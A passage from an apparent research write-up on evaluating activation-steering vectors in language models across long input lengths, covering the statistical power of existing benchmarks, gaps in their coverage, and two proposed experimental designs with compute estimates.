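Published tests are often too small for the effects they look for. Pinto used 200 items per set-up. With that many separate items at each length and a rate near 80%, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The long-document test of Siu and colleagues had 180 questions and accuracy near 26%. If the steered and unsteered runs are treated as independent, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 13 points, and the largest change they saw was 6.1 points. *AxBench* scores only five instructions per concept once it has chosen the dose, which is enough for an average over 500 concepts but too few for a developer to evaluate a single vector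 for deployment.

### What published tests cover

Steering benchmarks mostly vary the dose and keep the input short. Tests of long-context ability vary the length, and sometimes the depth, without steering.

| Test | Input | Longest output | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, *AxBench* | One instruction | 128 tokens | 14 |
| Yang and colleagues | One instruction or test question | 128 tokens for concepts, 150 for harmful requests, 1,024 for maths and detailed instructions | 14 for most steering methods |
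| Luo and colleagues | 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, five lengths | A short answer | One result per length |
| Hidden-sentence test for retrieval heads | 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, 20 lengths and 10 depths | About a sentence | No steering |
| *LongGuard* | 256 to 32,768 words | A safety label | No steering |

None of these tests tries each dose at several lengths. The steering benchmarks differ from coding-agent sessions much more in input length than in output length. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the typical output was not far above the 128-token limit, but the history before it was more than a thousand times as long as a typical benchmark instruction.

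A short limit on response length still matters for chat. In a human study for *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, some responses stopped mid-sentence at 128 tokens, and raters were told to ignore this when judging fluency. This avoids penalizing methods for the cutoff, but the study would not detect a model that starts repeating itself at token 300.

Yang and colleagues test whether steering still works when the prompt is in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The target concept often appeared as strongly as it did in English, but steering reduced relevance and fluency more. Long inputs could have a similar effect, and an evaluation that measured only the target behaviour would miss it.

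### A minimal and a fuller design

Longer prompts take much more compute. If the tested lengths double from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, the longest prompts use about as many tokens as all the others together. The two designs below assume one model, one vector and a task like the quotation-mark test, where a single answer is enough to measure the effect, the utility and the coherence.

| | Minimal | Fuller |
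|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 1K, 8K, 64K | 1K to 64K in doublings |
| Position of the key passage | Random | 10%, 50% and 90% depth, and 200 tokens before the question |
| Doses besides zero | Half, one and two times the short-chat dose | Five, placed after a pilot |
| Random vectors, at the short-chat dose | 1 | 5 |
| Items per length and condition | 250 | 1,000, split between the four positions |
| Input tokens | About 91 million | About 1.4 billion |

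The minimal design would have easily detected the 52-point drop in query steering's success rate between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. It can't rule out drops much smaller than 10 points, fit a dose-response curve or measure the effect of depth precisely. The fuller design can do all three but takes about 15 times as much compute.

The compute needed also depends on which tokens the vector edits. If it edits only output tokens, every dose and random vector can start from the same cached prompt, and the fuller design needs about 127 million input tokens instead of 1.4 billion. If it edits all tokens, the keys and values differ between conditions, so each condition has to process the whole prompt again.

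A developer with a limited budget should run the minimal design first and, if a drop appears, look for its cause next. Both designs already use neutral padding. Adding the other four designs at 16,000 tokens, with 250 items each and unsteered, steered and random-vector runs, takes about 48 million more input tokens. This is a better use of the budget than filling in the grid, because dilution and format problems need different fixes.

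Researchers who want to make a general claim should add a second model before they add more lengths. Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods, one of them on 36 models, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Testing one model at many lengths and positions can't show whether an intervention's effect on another model falls at 4,000 tokens, at 64,000 or not at all.
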